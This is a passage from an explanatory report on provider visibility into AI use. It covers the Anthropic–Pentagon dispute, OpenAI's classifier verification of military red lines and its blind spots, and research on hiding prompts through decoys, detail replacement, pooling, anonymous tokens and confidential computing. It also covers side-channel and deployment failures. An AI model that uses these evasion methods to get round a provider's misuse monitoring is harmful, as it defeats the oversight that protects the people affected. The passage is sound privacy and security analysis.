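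A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with Anthropic's usage policy. The company couldn't have checked this from prompts, so its confidence must have come from what the Pentagon or its contractors reported, or from an assumption that they would follow the rules.

### What Anthropic could learn without the prompts

A provider that cannot see a customer's prompts can still learn about the customer's plans from their other dealings. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the CDC and outside partners to fix the problem. To correct unwanted refusals, a provider usually needs to know what kinds of requests the model refused, so a complaint can reveal the work the customer wants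 to do.

Contract negotiations are another source of evidence about a customer's intentions. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed except for its prohibitions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon's refusal to accept these made it somewhat more likely that it wanted to use Claude for those purposes. But it might have objected in principle to a supplier setting rules for the military, as Hegseth said, and it would then have negotiated in much the same way.

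According to Michael, Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the prohibitions. He interpreted this as a demand for a role in approving operations. Although Anthropic couldn't read the department's prompts, it would have learned from such a call that a sensitive operation was underway or about to begin. Michael's account is the only evidence of the proposal in the record that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed.

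### The litigation

When Anthropic refused to drop the prohibitions, Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The designations bar the company from certain defence work. In a supporting memo, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

In August 2026, Lin struck down the designation under one of these laws, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic had no access to deployed models and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

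In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the majority's concern that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. Anthropic had argued that it had no "kill switch", but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The judges wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would eventually need newer versions.

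The majority was concerned with Anthropic's influence over what Claude will do. Anthropic can have that influence without seeing how the military uses Claude. For example, a developer could train a model to refuse a whole category of requests without ever learning whether anyone had made such a request.

The judges also disagreed about whether the government had to establish Anthropic's intentions. The majority accepted that the company might have noble motives but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny reported that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, argued that the law covers only intentional and deceptive subversion.

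On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending then, and the September decision remains in force unless the court overturns it.

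### OpenAI's negotiated view

On February 27, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

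OpenAI negotiated more access than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI operates and updates. These include classifiers, which OpenAI says let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. OpenAI employees with security clearances also work with the department. Claude Gov already assigned risk scores to prompts, so the main difference is that OpenAI controls the system that produces the results.

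The public terms don't specify who receives an alert, whether OpenAI stores the text that triggered it, or whether managers without clearances can learn about the alert. OpenAI could therefore get anything from occasional warnings to a detailed view of military work. To improve a classifier, its operator usually has to examine some of its mistakes, and here the misclassified text could contain secret plans. A foreign government considering similar terms would also have to consider whether the US government could compel the provider to hand over what it saw.

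### What the classifiers could detect

A classifier can identify a request's topic much more easily than it can determine whether the use is forbidden. Applying each of OpenAI's red lines would require facts that prompts often leave out.

| Red line | Requests that a classifier might notice | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | Combining or summarising records about many people | Whether the people are Americans, where the records came from, and what the law allows |
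| Directing autonomous weapons | Ranking targets or writing control software | Whether a person approves each attack |
| High-stakes automated decisions | Scoring people one after another | Whether an official makes the decision or simply follows the score |

The wording of the contract makes verification harder. One clause bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. If a search of foreign messages brings up thousands of Americans, OpenAI could perhaps see this, but the clause applies only if someone intended it. Another clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law or policy requires human control. To apply that clause, a classifier would need information about the policy for the particular weapon.

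A drone that has lost its connection can't call a cloud model, so OpenAI has good reason to say that its cloud-only arrangement won't put its model inside such a weapon. But a cloud model could choose targets before launch or help engineers write a weapon's software. OpenAI's statement that its technology "cannot" power autonomous weapons under the agreement is too strong if it includes those uses.

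False alarms would also be a problem, because forbidden requests are probably rare among the department's lawful ones. Mass surveillance should be easier to detect than an isolated violation because it takes many requests, so one office might set off the classifier hundreds of times. But an office that lawfully studies foreign communications might do the same, so someone would have to read the text or question the staff.

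OpenAI can verify some terms more easily. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI can check this without judging anyone's purpose if it can see which agency each account belongs to. However, an analyst at a permitted office could still run requests for a colleague at an excluded agency, and the account records wouldn't show it.

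OpenAI is probably right that its arrangement gives it a better chance of noticing a violation than a usage policy alone would. It hasn't published the classifiers' error rates or the results of any test in which cleared staff tried to cross the red lines unnoticed. Either would help outsiders judge how reliable the promised verification is, and a test could use invented documents to avoid revealing military secrets.

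### What the contract files add

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract files that *The Intercept* obtained through a lawsuit. In one heavily redacted file, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The file expands a 2025 agreement to develop prototypes for the military. A separate document indicates that both sides signed an expanded version on February 6, three weeks before their agreement on classified networks.

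OpenAI and the Pentagon say the file was a draft and that the final contract doesn't contain the phrase. *The Intercept* had requested only final contracts, and none of the files it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the file was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after *The Intercept* had contacted OpenAI. The files are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the clause, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed it, but they don't establish that OpenAI accepted it.

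The request isn't much evidence that the Pentagon planned to cross a red line either. The CDC had trouble with refusals during ordinary public health work, and a military customer would expect many more, because much of its lawful work involves weapons and attacks.

A model that refuses a forbidden request stops that attempt, although the Takaichi case shows that the user may carry on without the model. If OpenAI's models refused fewer requests and a classifier only recorded the forbidden ones, OpenAI would learn of a violation after its technology had already helped with it.

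## Tests of query obfuscation and anonymous access

The US military could keep its prompts from Anthropic because it ran Claude on classified systems that Anthropic couldn't reach. Most customers have to send their prompts to the provider, so they can only disguise what they are asking or hide who is asking. Query obfuscation means changing, mixing or adding requests so that an observer can't tell what someone wants to know. Researchers first tested it on web searches, which expose people in much the same way as prompts do.

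### Decoy searches on the web

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by roughly 650,000 users for researchers to study. It had replaced usernames with numbers, but this didn't keep everyone anonymous. Schneier (2006), in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, quotes a *New York Times* report that identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, for several people called Arnold and for homes sold in a local subdivision. AOL withdrew the file within days, but others had already copied it.

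Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) describe TrackMeNot, a free browser extension that sent decoy searches to hide the user's real ones. People downloaded it more than 350,000 times. It took its first search terms from news feeds and lists of popular searches, then gradually replaced them with words from the results pages. By default it sent about ten searches an hour. It could also send bursts of related searches and click on results, as a person would.

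*On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (Peddinti and Saxena, 2010) tested whether a search engine could filter out TrackMeNot's decoys. The researchers took three months of searches by 60 people from the AOL file, trained ordinary classifiers on the first two months, and mixed the third month's searches with decoys. On average, the classifiers identified 48.88% of the real searches and mistook 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. At these rates, if someone made 300 searches in a month while TrackMeNot sent 2,400 decoys, the search engine would identify about 147 of the real searches that month and mistake about one decoy for a real search every two months. The results varied widely between users, and the classifiers found every real search for some but fewer than 10% for others.

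Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, tried to separate real searches from TrackMeNot's decoys without using any search history. People often make several related searches in a row, whereas TrackMeNot mostly picked its terms at random, so the researchers grouped searches by meaning and labelled the largest group as real. In two single-day logs, every search they labelled real was real, but they found only 15% and 25% of the user's searches. In their largest log, with 600 searches over several days, only one in eight of the searches they labelled real was real, because so many decoys had accumulated that they formed groups of their own. The study had only three users, so these figures are rough.

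A paper on a later version, *TrackMeNot* (2011), acknowledges that the early versions were fairly simple and gave no strong privacy guarantee.

Decoys can also cause trouble for the person they are meant to protect. Peddinti and Saxena recount that critics worried TrackMeNot might search for bombings or drugs on a user's behalf. With an AI provider, a poorly chosen decoy could trigger a misuse classifier, and the provider might then keep the text much longer than usual.

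### Hiding the question or hiding its topic

Better decoys would help, but only up to a point. Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues (2023), in *Web Privacy*, studied software that sends each real search in a block of N searches that all look equally plausible. Let C be the best chance an observer has of guessing the topic of the real search. Let I be the best chance of picking out the exact search for an observer who already knows roughly what it is about. They proved that

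C × I ≥ 1/N

provided that the observer's knowledge of the topic is at least as specific as the topic the user wants to hide.

If a customer hides one real search among nine decoys on unrelated topics, an observer has a 10% chance of guessing its topic, but an observer who learns the topic can find the search at once. For example, if a trade magazine reports that the furniture retailer is interested in Poland, nine decoys about other subjects will no longer hide its question about warehouses near Poznań. Decoys on the same topic as the real search hide the exact search but reveal the topic. The best even compromise gives an observer about a 32% chance of guessing the topic and the same chance of finding the search once the topic is known. In a simulation, the researchers' own decoy software did clearly worse than this limit.

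Houssiau and colleagues also reject the common defence that such tools are a protest against data collection and needn't be perfect. They object that developers also promote the tools as privacy protection, and that a search engine can remove the decoys from old logs when someone invents a better attack.

### Replacing sensitive details

For language models, the simplest method is to replace sensitive details before the prompt leaves the customer's computer and restore them in the answer. The retailer's software might change "Poznań" to "[P1]" in the prompt and change it back in the reply.

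The difficulty is choosing what to replace. Gu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PromptGraph*, describe software that divides a prompt into phrases and gives each one a privacy score. A phrase scores highly if a rule recognises it, as with an email address, or if hiding it makes a sensitive fact about the user harder to infer. The software also scores the links between phrases by testing how much harder it becomes to reconstruct one when the other is missing. It then looks for the set of phrases with the largest value of

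(sum of privacy scores) − 0.2 × (sum of the link scores that hiding them would break)

so it tends to leave a phrase alone when the rest of the prompt depends on it.

The researchers assumed an honest-but-curious provider that sees the altered prompt, its own reply and a description of the method. In tests with three small models, attackers recovered the exact hidden details in about 5% of cases, but inferred what kind of sensitive fact they concealed in about 35%. An attacker might work out that the retailer is looking abroad without learning that [P1] is Poznań. The researchers also excluded attackers who hold other records about the user. This is a large exclusion, because the provider may find the city's name in the retailer's earlier prompts.

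PromptGraph needs no extra requests and took about 1.1 seconds to process a prompt of 256 phrases. The loss of accuracy is harder to judge because Gu and colleagues give no results for unprotected prompts. PromptGraph beat six other privacy tools in six of nine comparisons, but one of the models answered only 24.8% of medical exam questions correctly, which would be no better than guessing if each question had four options.

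One version of the software ignored context and hid only details its rules recognised. With the same model, it scored 0.65 for the quality of generated code, compared with 0.54 for the full version. But it also let attackers infer the kind of sensitive fact in 55% of cases, compared with 35% for the full version. The model often needs the ordinary words around a secret to do the task.

### Sending decoy prompts

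*Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind TrackMeNot to language models. The software splits a prompt into an opening and an ending. It adds random noise to the opening, and a small model on the customer's computer writes several alternative endings to fit. The software then adds noise to all the endings, real and decoy, shuffles them and sends them to the provider. The provider answers every version, and the software keeps only the answer to the real one.

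The observer is a provider trying to pick the real ending out of the shuffled batch. The formal privacy measure is a form of differential privacy in which the limit on telling two endings apart depends on how close they are in meaning. It protects better against telling Poznań from Wrocław than against telling a warehouse from a takeover, so a customer gets the weakest guarantee where the difference matters most.

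The researchers also had the small model GPT-4o-mini try to identify the real ending:

| Decoys | Chance of a correct random guess | GPT-4o-mini's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 22.7% |
| 19 | 5% | 13.3% |
| 29 | 3.3% | 10.3% |

More decoys made the real ending harder to find, but the model's advantage over random guessing grew from about 2.3 times to 3.1 times. A current model would probably do better. Decoys made of random words were nearly useless. A simpler attack, based on picking the most natural text, identified the real ending in film reviews 98% of the time.

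The protection had little effect on accuracy. On 500 real questions from WildChat, the collection of conversations used in the re-identification study, a larger model answered 72.6% correctly with and without the protection.

The main burden is computing, because 24 decoys leave the provider with 25 prompts to process. It can process their shared opening once, which cut processing time from 3.9 seconds to 1.0 when the opening made up 80% of a prompt of about a thousand tokens (word fragments). But the provider would still have to write 25 answers, and a commercial provider would normally charge for all of them. The time saved also depends on a long opening, which the decoys don't hide and only the added noise protects.

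### Pooling many users' prompts

Customers can share the cost of decoys if enough of them ask similar things. *SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides each prompt into a general instruction and private details. In "compare warehouse rents near Poznań", the private detail is "Poznań". The customer's software encrypts the city's name so that only the provider can read it, then sends it to an intermediary with the instruction and a list of plausible alternatives, such as Leipzig and Brno.

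An intermediary collects prompts with the same instruction from many customers, adds decoy versions, shuffles them and forwards the batch. The provider answers every prompt without knowing who asked what. The provider then scrambles each answer so that the intermediary can pass it on but not read it.

This design assumes two observers, the provider and the intermediary, that are both honest but curious. The protection fails if they work together. Mai and colleagues propose using a chain of intermediaries, so that the protection holds as long as one of them is honest.

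The privacy measure is a relaxed form of differential privacy that covers only the private details, and only within the list of plausible alternatives. Epsilon is set at 1, so the batch can change the provider's odds that a particular detail is present by a factor of at most about 2.7. In a practical test, classifiers used to separate real prompts from decoys scored at most 63%, compared with about 80% when the intermediary combined details at random without checking that they made sense together.

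Accuracy stayed within about 1% of normal, but fell by about 5% on average when customers first shortened their prompts to make them easier to group. The reported saving of up to 5.6 times is relative to customers who each send their own decoys. A business question had about 49 decoy versions on average, so even with the largest saving, a protected question would cost roughly nine times as much as an unprotected one. With batches of 100 prompts instead of 5,000, the saving was only about twofold. The provider must also decrypt the details and charge only once for identical prompts, which commercial interfaces may not do.

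SharedRequest works best for questions that many people ask. If only one customer wants to know how to merge two furniture retailers' stock systems, the intermediary has nobody to pool that request with. It can wait for similar prompts, which delays the answer, or suggest a more general question, which makes the answer less useful. Both the intermediary and the provider can also see the instruction, which may reveal a plan the company wants to keep secret.

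### Removing the customer's identity

An anonymising proxy removes the sender's name and network address but does not change the prompt. *Web search query privacy* (Peddinti and Saxena, 2014) describes networks that do this for searches by passing them through a series of relay servers. The customer gets the usual answer and sends no extra requests. If the customer's software encrypts the prompt for the provider, the proxy's operator can see who sent it and the provider can see what it contains, but neither can see both unless they share information.

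Payment can undo this protection, because a card number or a company's access key identifies the customer no matter how many relays the prompt passes through. Blind signatures, a technique the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s, can separate payment from use. The customer's software creates a random serial number, scrambles it and sends it to the provider with the payment. The provider signs the scrambled number, and the software unscrambles it without invalidating the signature. The signed number is a token the customer can spend on a request. The provider can check its signature and confirm that the token hasn't been spent, but it can't tell which purchase the token came from.

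Anonymous access tokens hide a customer only among the other customers who bought them. If one company buys 50,000 tokens on Monday and somebody spends 50,000 on Tuesday, the provider can make a good guess that the spender is that company. The text of the queries can also identify the sender, as the re-identification experiments showed.

The provider can still check each anonymous prompt for misuse, but it can't compare activity across sessions, which OpenAI and Anthropic consider necessary for detecting some attacks. A lawful anonymous service for businesses would therefore probably need an intermediary that verifies its customers and enforces the provider's rules.

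### What repetition reveals

All the tests of the 2026 systems used separate prompts, whereas a company returns to the same subject for months. Suppose the retailer's software has a list of 1,000 business topics. In each session it sends prompts about one real topic and nine decoys drawn at random from the other 999. If all ten look equally plausible, the provider has a 10% chance of guessing the real one.

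The retailer then returns to Polish warehouses in a second session, and the software draws nine new decoys. Each decoy from the first session has a 9 in 999 chance of coming up again, so the number we should expect to recur is

9 × 9/999 ≈ 0.08

In about 92% of cases, no decoy appears in both sessions, so Polish warehouses is the only topic they share. If the topic comes up in a third session, the expected number of decoys appearing in all three is about 0.0007. Decoys that hid the topic well in one session now offer almost no protection, even though each one was plausible.

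Using the same nine decoys every time would prevent this, because all ten topics would recur and the provider's chance of picking out the real one would stay at 10%. RootGuard, the defence for medical agents described earlier, reuses a stored noisy value for the same reason.

But as the retailer's real project moves from rents to leases, then to payroll and recruitment, each fixed decoy would have to develop just as convincingly. All the topics also have to change together. If the retailer drops Poland and starts planning a takeover while the nine decoys continue, the provider sees one topic disappear and another replace it, which exposes both plans.

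The calculation assumes that the provider knows the two sessions came from the same customer. Anonymous access would make it harder to link the sessions, so decoys and proxies should work better together than separately.

Mai and colleagues also point out that if several users in a pooled batch ask about the same city while each decoy city appears once, the repeated city is obviously real. Their intermediary therefore adds a random number of copies of every version of a query. This addresses repetition only within a single batch. The epsilons, which measure privacy loss, still add up when a customer sends the same detail in batch after batch.

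### Hiding a long project

A company may be able to hide the name of a city and still reveal that it is expanding abroad. The methods differ a good deal in how well they would handle the retailer's Polish project:

| Method | Hiding "Poznań" in one prompt | Hiding the project over several months |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing details | Good, if the software recognises the name as sensitive | Poor, because questions about foreign leases, payroll and hiring remain |
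| Decoy prompts | Fairly good, if the decoys are plausible | Poor with new decoys each time; better with complete decoy projects, at many times the cost |
| Pooling | Good for common questions | Poor, because the instructions remain readable and later requests become more specific |
| Anonymising proxy | None, because the provider reads the text | Possibly good at hiding whose project it is, if the text doesn't identify the company |

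These are judgements from how the methods work, since nobody has tested them on a company's project.

Follow-up messages make decoys easier to identify. Houssiau and colleagues warn that a search engine could learn which search was real from what the user clicked on afterwards. A customer of an AI provider reveals even more by continuing the conversation. If the retailer receives ten answers and replies to only one, the provider knows which question was real. To hide this, the software would have to invent replies to the other nine, and then to the answers those replies produced. *Ask in the Crowd* leaves multi-turn conversations to future work.

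Files are harder to disguise than questions. A decoy for a 40-page lease has to be another 40-page lease, with consistent parties, dates and rents. Replacing the names in the real lease still leaves the floor area, loading bays and Polish legal terms visible to the provider.

Code is even harder to obfuscate. The model uses names such as "polish_vat_rate" to work out what the code does, so hiding them makes its help worse, and the program can break if the model changes a placeholder in one place. Even in PromptGraph's tests, which used short programming exercises, a simple tool that removed only text matching fixed patterns produced better code with two of the three models.

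An agent presents all these difficulties, and each of its steps depends on the one before. A convincing decoy agent would need an invented project, with files that change as it edits them. Pooling wouldn't help either, because no other customer is working on the retailer's code. A proxy can carry an agent's traffic unchanged, but that traffic would still contain the project descriptions that made coding sessions relatively easy to link.

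### The argument that this research neglects context

Ganesh and colleagues argue that researchers working on prompt privacy are looking for a universal tool that can't exist. They started with 228 papers from four surveys and found 31 about protecting prompts. More than three-quarters of these proposed a single method for every use of a language model, and more than half didn't discuss their limitations.

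They mainly argue that what needs hiding depends on who is asking, why, and whom they want to hide it from. One of their invented users wants help with casual emails and mainly needs to avoid sharing unnecessary personal details, so replacing names is probably enough. Another summarises confidential documents for her employer. Replacing names would protect her too little, and adding noise would spoil her summaries.

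They also think better engineering won't remove the conflict. Methods with formal guarantees usually measure how similar two texts are by comparing lists of numbers, but texts with similar numbers can have importantly different meanings. For example, noise might replace a medicine's name with that of a similar medicine, which hides the original name but still suggests the illness. A tool that adapted to every situation would demand a lot of knowledge from its users, while an easy-to-use one would have to make assumptions that are sometimes wrong.

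Ganesh and colleagues dispute that an imperfect general tool is better than nothing. They argue that people who feel protected may share more than they otherwise would, and that companies already advertise such tools as complete solutions. These are good reasons to state a tool's limits clearly, but weaker reasons to avoid general tools, because software that removes account numbers still helps people who would have pasted them in anyway.

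The tests of the three 2026 systems support the criticism where business secrets are concerned. SharedRequest's business test used multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as marketing and economics. PromptGraph's tests used medical exam questions, chat summaries and the programming exercises. The attacks in *Ask in the Crowd* used material that included film reviews and encyclopedia text. These materials are reasonable for checking whether a hidden word stays hidden, but companies usually worry that someone will notice what their requests have in common.

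A test in context would use several months of requests from one organisation. Researchers could give an observer model the original requests, then a protected version, and compare how often it identified plans recorded in the organisation's internal papers from each. They would also need to measure how much the protection worsened the answers staff received.

Ganesh and colleagues recommend such evaluations, along with separate systems for different kinds of work and better training for users. Separate systems are the most useful of these for a company with one important secret. The retailer could run a weaker model on its own computers for the Polish project and keep using the provider for everything else. This would protect the plan better than any disguise tested so far, as long as staff used the retailer's own model for all work on the project.

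## What confidential computing and encryption hide from the provider

A company that runs its own model has to do without the strongest ones. With confidential computing, it might not have to give them up, because the provider keeps the model but runs it inside a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected hardware that OpenMined used in its pilot.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes three properties of a confidential computing environment. Nothing else on the machine, including the operating system, can read its memory. Debugging tools that could observe the model running don't work inside it. The hardware can issue a signed report of the software running there, which a remote customer can check.

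### One confidential request, step by step

Suppose the furniture retailer asks a confidential service to compare warehouse rents near Poznań. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes such a request in detail, and other services work in much the same way:

1. As the server starts up, its hardware computes a fingerprint of each program it loads. Changing a single character of a program changes its fingerprint.
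2. The hardware signs the fingerprints with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. This signed report is the remote attestation.
3. The retailer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a public list of approved programs. If anything fails to match, it sends nothing.
4. The retailer's software and the trusted execution environment agree on a temporary key that exists nowhere else, and the software encrypts the prompt with it. The provider's other machines can carry the prompt but can't read it.
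5. The environment decrypts the prompt and runs the model. Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), so the main processor encrypts the data again for the short trip to the GPU, which decrypts it in its own protected memory.
6. The environment encrypts the answer, returns it and discards the conversation.

The attestation has to cover the temporary key as well as the programs. Otherwise a dishonest operator could show the retailer a genuine report from a protected machine while collecting the retailer's prompts on an unprotected one.

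### Whom the customer still has to trust

The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the check depends on the manufacturer's signature. InfoQ (2025) cites an online commenter's worry that a manufacturer holds the keys and could share access, willingly or under compulsion. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, its newest system tries to limit this risk by requiring attestation that goes back to at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. One compromised manufacturer therefore shouldn't be enough to defeat the check.

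The customer also relies on whoever has reviewed the software, because a fingerprint identifies which program is running but doesn't show what the program does. Somebody has to read the source code and then confirm that it produces exactly the program with that fingerprint. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's system in 2025, outsiders couldn't confirm that match. The auditors rated this a high-severity problem because a back door might need only one changed instruction.

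Finally, the customer depends on the provider, which writes the next version of the software and decides what the logs contain. Even an accurate attestation doesn't protect the customer if the approved program leaks data. For example, a provider could add a classifier that labels each conversation by business purpose and sends only the label out of the protected hardware. The provider would know that a retailer was "planning foreign expansion" without reading its prompts. The customer would find out only if an auditor noticed the change.

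Engineers need some information from a service to fix it, but the logs that provide it can expose user data. Meta allows only a limited set of log lines, such as error messages, to leave the protected environment. It plans to let researchers inspect the programs and report any log that could expose user data.

### Apple, Google and Meta

Three large companies run systems of this kind for consumers.

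| System | Hardware | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's servers since 2024 | Apple's own chips | The published programs, and live servers in a research mode |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud, announced in June 2026 | Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip | The same access, promised by Apple, plus open-source software for the host machines |
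| Google's Private AI Compute, since November 2025 | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | Fingerprints of the programs; auditors can examine the programs themselves |
| Meta's Private Processing, the basis of Incognito Chat since May 2026 | Processors and GPUs with confidential modes | The programs, a third-party log of their fingerprints and some source code, as planned in 2025 |

Apple's extension to Google Cloud divides control best. Apple approves the software, Google houses the machines, and Intel and Nvidia make the main chips, so reading a user's prompts should require either a serious flaw or cooperation between companies. Apple also keeps a permanent list of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to slip in an altered one. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Google's engineers worked with Apple to write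 the software that runs the host machines, and that this software is open source. But Apple described the summer of 2026 as a preview period in which it would build up to the full set of protections. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers continue alongside Google's, and that Apple planned to publish its updated security guide later in the year.

Google's system requires users to trust a single company much more. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a user's device checks the first server it reaches, that server checks the ones behind it, and those checks rely on Google's internal records. Google also designed the AI chips, which it describes as comparable to a typical trusted execution environment. NCC Group, an outside auditor, reviewed the architecture, the encryption software and the relay that hides users' network addresses. At launch, however, Google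 was still only planning to let experts inspect the attestation evidence itself. Google first used the system for suggestions on its Pixel 10 phones and summaries in its Recorder app, as TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini* reported.

Meta has applied its system to a full chatbot. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reports Meta's claim that nobody, including the company, can see the conversations. The server doesn't keep them, so users can't retrieve old chats, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*. WhatsApp can still see who opened the feature, as ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026) notes.

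All these systems hide individual conversations, but they don't necessarily stop a company from studying its users as a group. To gather statistics on how people use Private AI Compute, Google computes totals inside protected hardware and adds noise under differential privacy. Google can therefore see that interest in a subject is growing without learning who is interested.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

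OpenAI has begun to offer this protection for its strongest models, though only to a few customers. On November 25, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference, which runs prompts on attested confidential hardware. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the product is in alpha and that OpenAI has given no date for general release. The company is still adding the hardware it would need.

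OpenAI will also have to fit its safety checks into the protected system. Even for customers with zero data retention, the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review and report them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. If the same rule applies to Private Inference, the protected hardware needs a way to send those images out. Customers would want auditors to confirm that nothing else can leave that way.

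Anthropic had published a design more than a year earlier. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its September arrangement, protects data differently, by storing monitored traffic in the customer's own cloud account. According to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, customers use their own encryption keys and Anthropic doesn't charge for the service. These terms cover what happens to a prompt after processing but don't address who could read it while the model is running. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, mentions a live test at OpenAI but only a white paper from Anthropic, which suggests but doesn't prove that Anthropic had no comparable service in November.

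Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, had already added confidential computing in September to Model Vault, which gives each business its own dedicated installation of a model. Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves the model so that auditors can check that it doesn't record or export data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that a provider might also want confidential computing to protect its model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. A developer could place its model in another company's data centre, or even in a customer's, without letting the operator copy it. For models with dangerous capabilities, the hardware could also keep the weights out of reach of the developer's own staff.

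Protecting both the customer and the developer creates a conflict over the software. Customers want outsiders to read every program that handles their prompts. But the order of a model's calculations is essentially its design, so publishing all the code could reveal what the developer wants to keep secret. A provider can instead show the code to auditors under a confidentiality agreement, which requires customers to trust the auditors. If it offers no way to check the software, customers have to trust the provider. The paper allows for this too and lists verification by the customer as optional.

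### What the protection costs

On recent hardware, slow processing is no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same server with and without the protection. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The slowdown was larger for training, at 10–13%.

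Those results needed careful tuning. With standard software and settings, the loss could reach 30–40%, mainly because the processor controls the GPU through a stream of small instructions. The protection encrypts that channel, so each instruction takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a simplified test, producing one step of text required 181 instructions, and the protection increased the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the researchers recorded all the instructions in advance and sent them as one package, the protected version took only 4% longer than the unprotected one.

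Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have a commercial reason to prefer low figures, but they describe the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. More importantly, they used only one server. The largest models may be spread over several, and the traffic between servers would also need encryption. They also didn't measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection works.

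### Failures in services that are already running

Several smaller companies sell access to open-weight models (models that anyone can download) running inside protected hardware. Miller describes three recent problems with such services, none of which involved breaking the chips.

The researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts sent to AI providers to see whether anyone would use them. OpenRouter, a marketplace that distributes requests among providers, disconnected three of them because of the exposure. One was apparently Phala, which sells only confidential inference. The affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker had also entered through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected hardware.

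At NEAR AI, the protection was on, but the approved software was flawed. An administrative function in the program that served the model had no password, and a second flaw exposed the function to the outside. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker used both flaws to run malicious code inside the trusted execution environment. Customers couldn't have learned of the flaws from the attestation, because the server was running the approved software. Volunteer reviewers had recorded the missing password in August without realising how an attacker could reach the function.

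The third problem concerned Venice, a reseller that advertises end-to-end encryption. The key for encrypting the answer was outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote it each time. Anyone who controlled that server could therefore have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed this.

Miller found that only one professional audit had covered any of the software behind these services. Apple, Google and Meta have far more money for security, so their systems probably have fewer flaws of this kind. Still, if a provider's claim that nobody can read a customer's prompts turns out to be false, a software flaw is the most likely reason.

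### Attacks, by the access they need

The easiest attack requires only observing the encrypted traffic. Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece, and the size and timing of the pieces depend on the words. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues used this side channel to reconstruct 29% of the answers they intercepted and infer the topic of 55%. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained classifiers to recognise conversations about money laundering with 28 models. They estimated that, for many of the models, an observer could find 5–20% of these conversations without false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering.

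Both studies concern outside eavesdroppers, but the operator of a confidential service also sees the encrypted traffic. It could in principle train a classifier to recognise questions about takeovers and apply it to traffic it can't read. Providers can make this much harder by adding random padding to the answers, and several did so after the Microsoft study. A customer would want to know that the padding happens inside the protected hardware, where the operator can't remove it.

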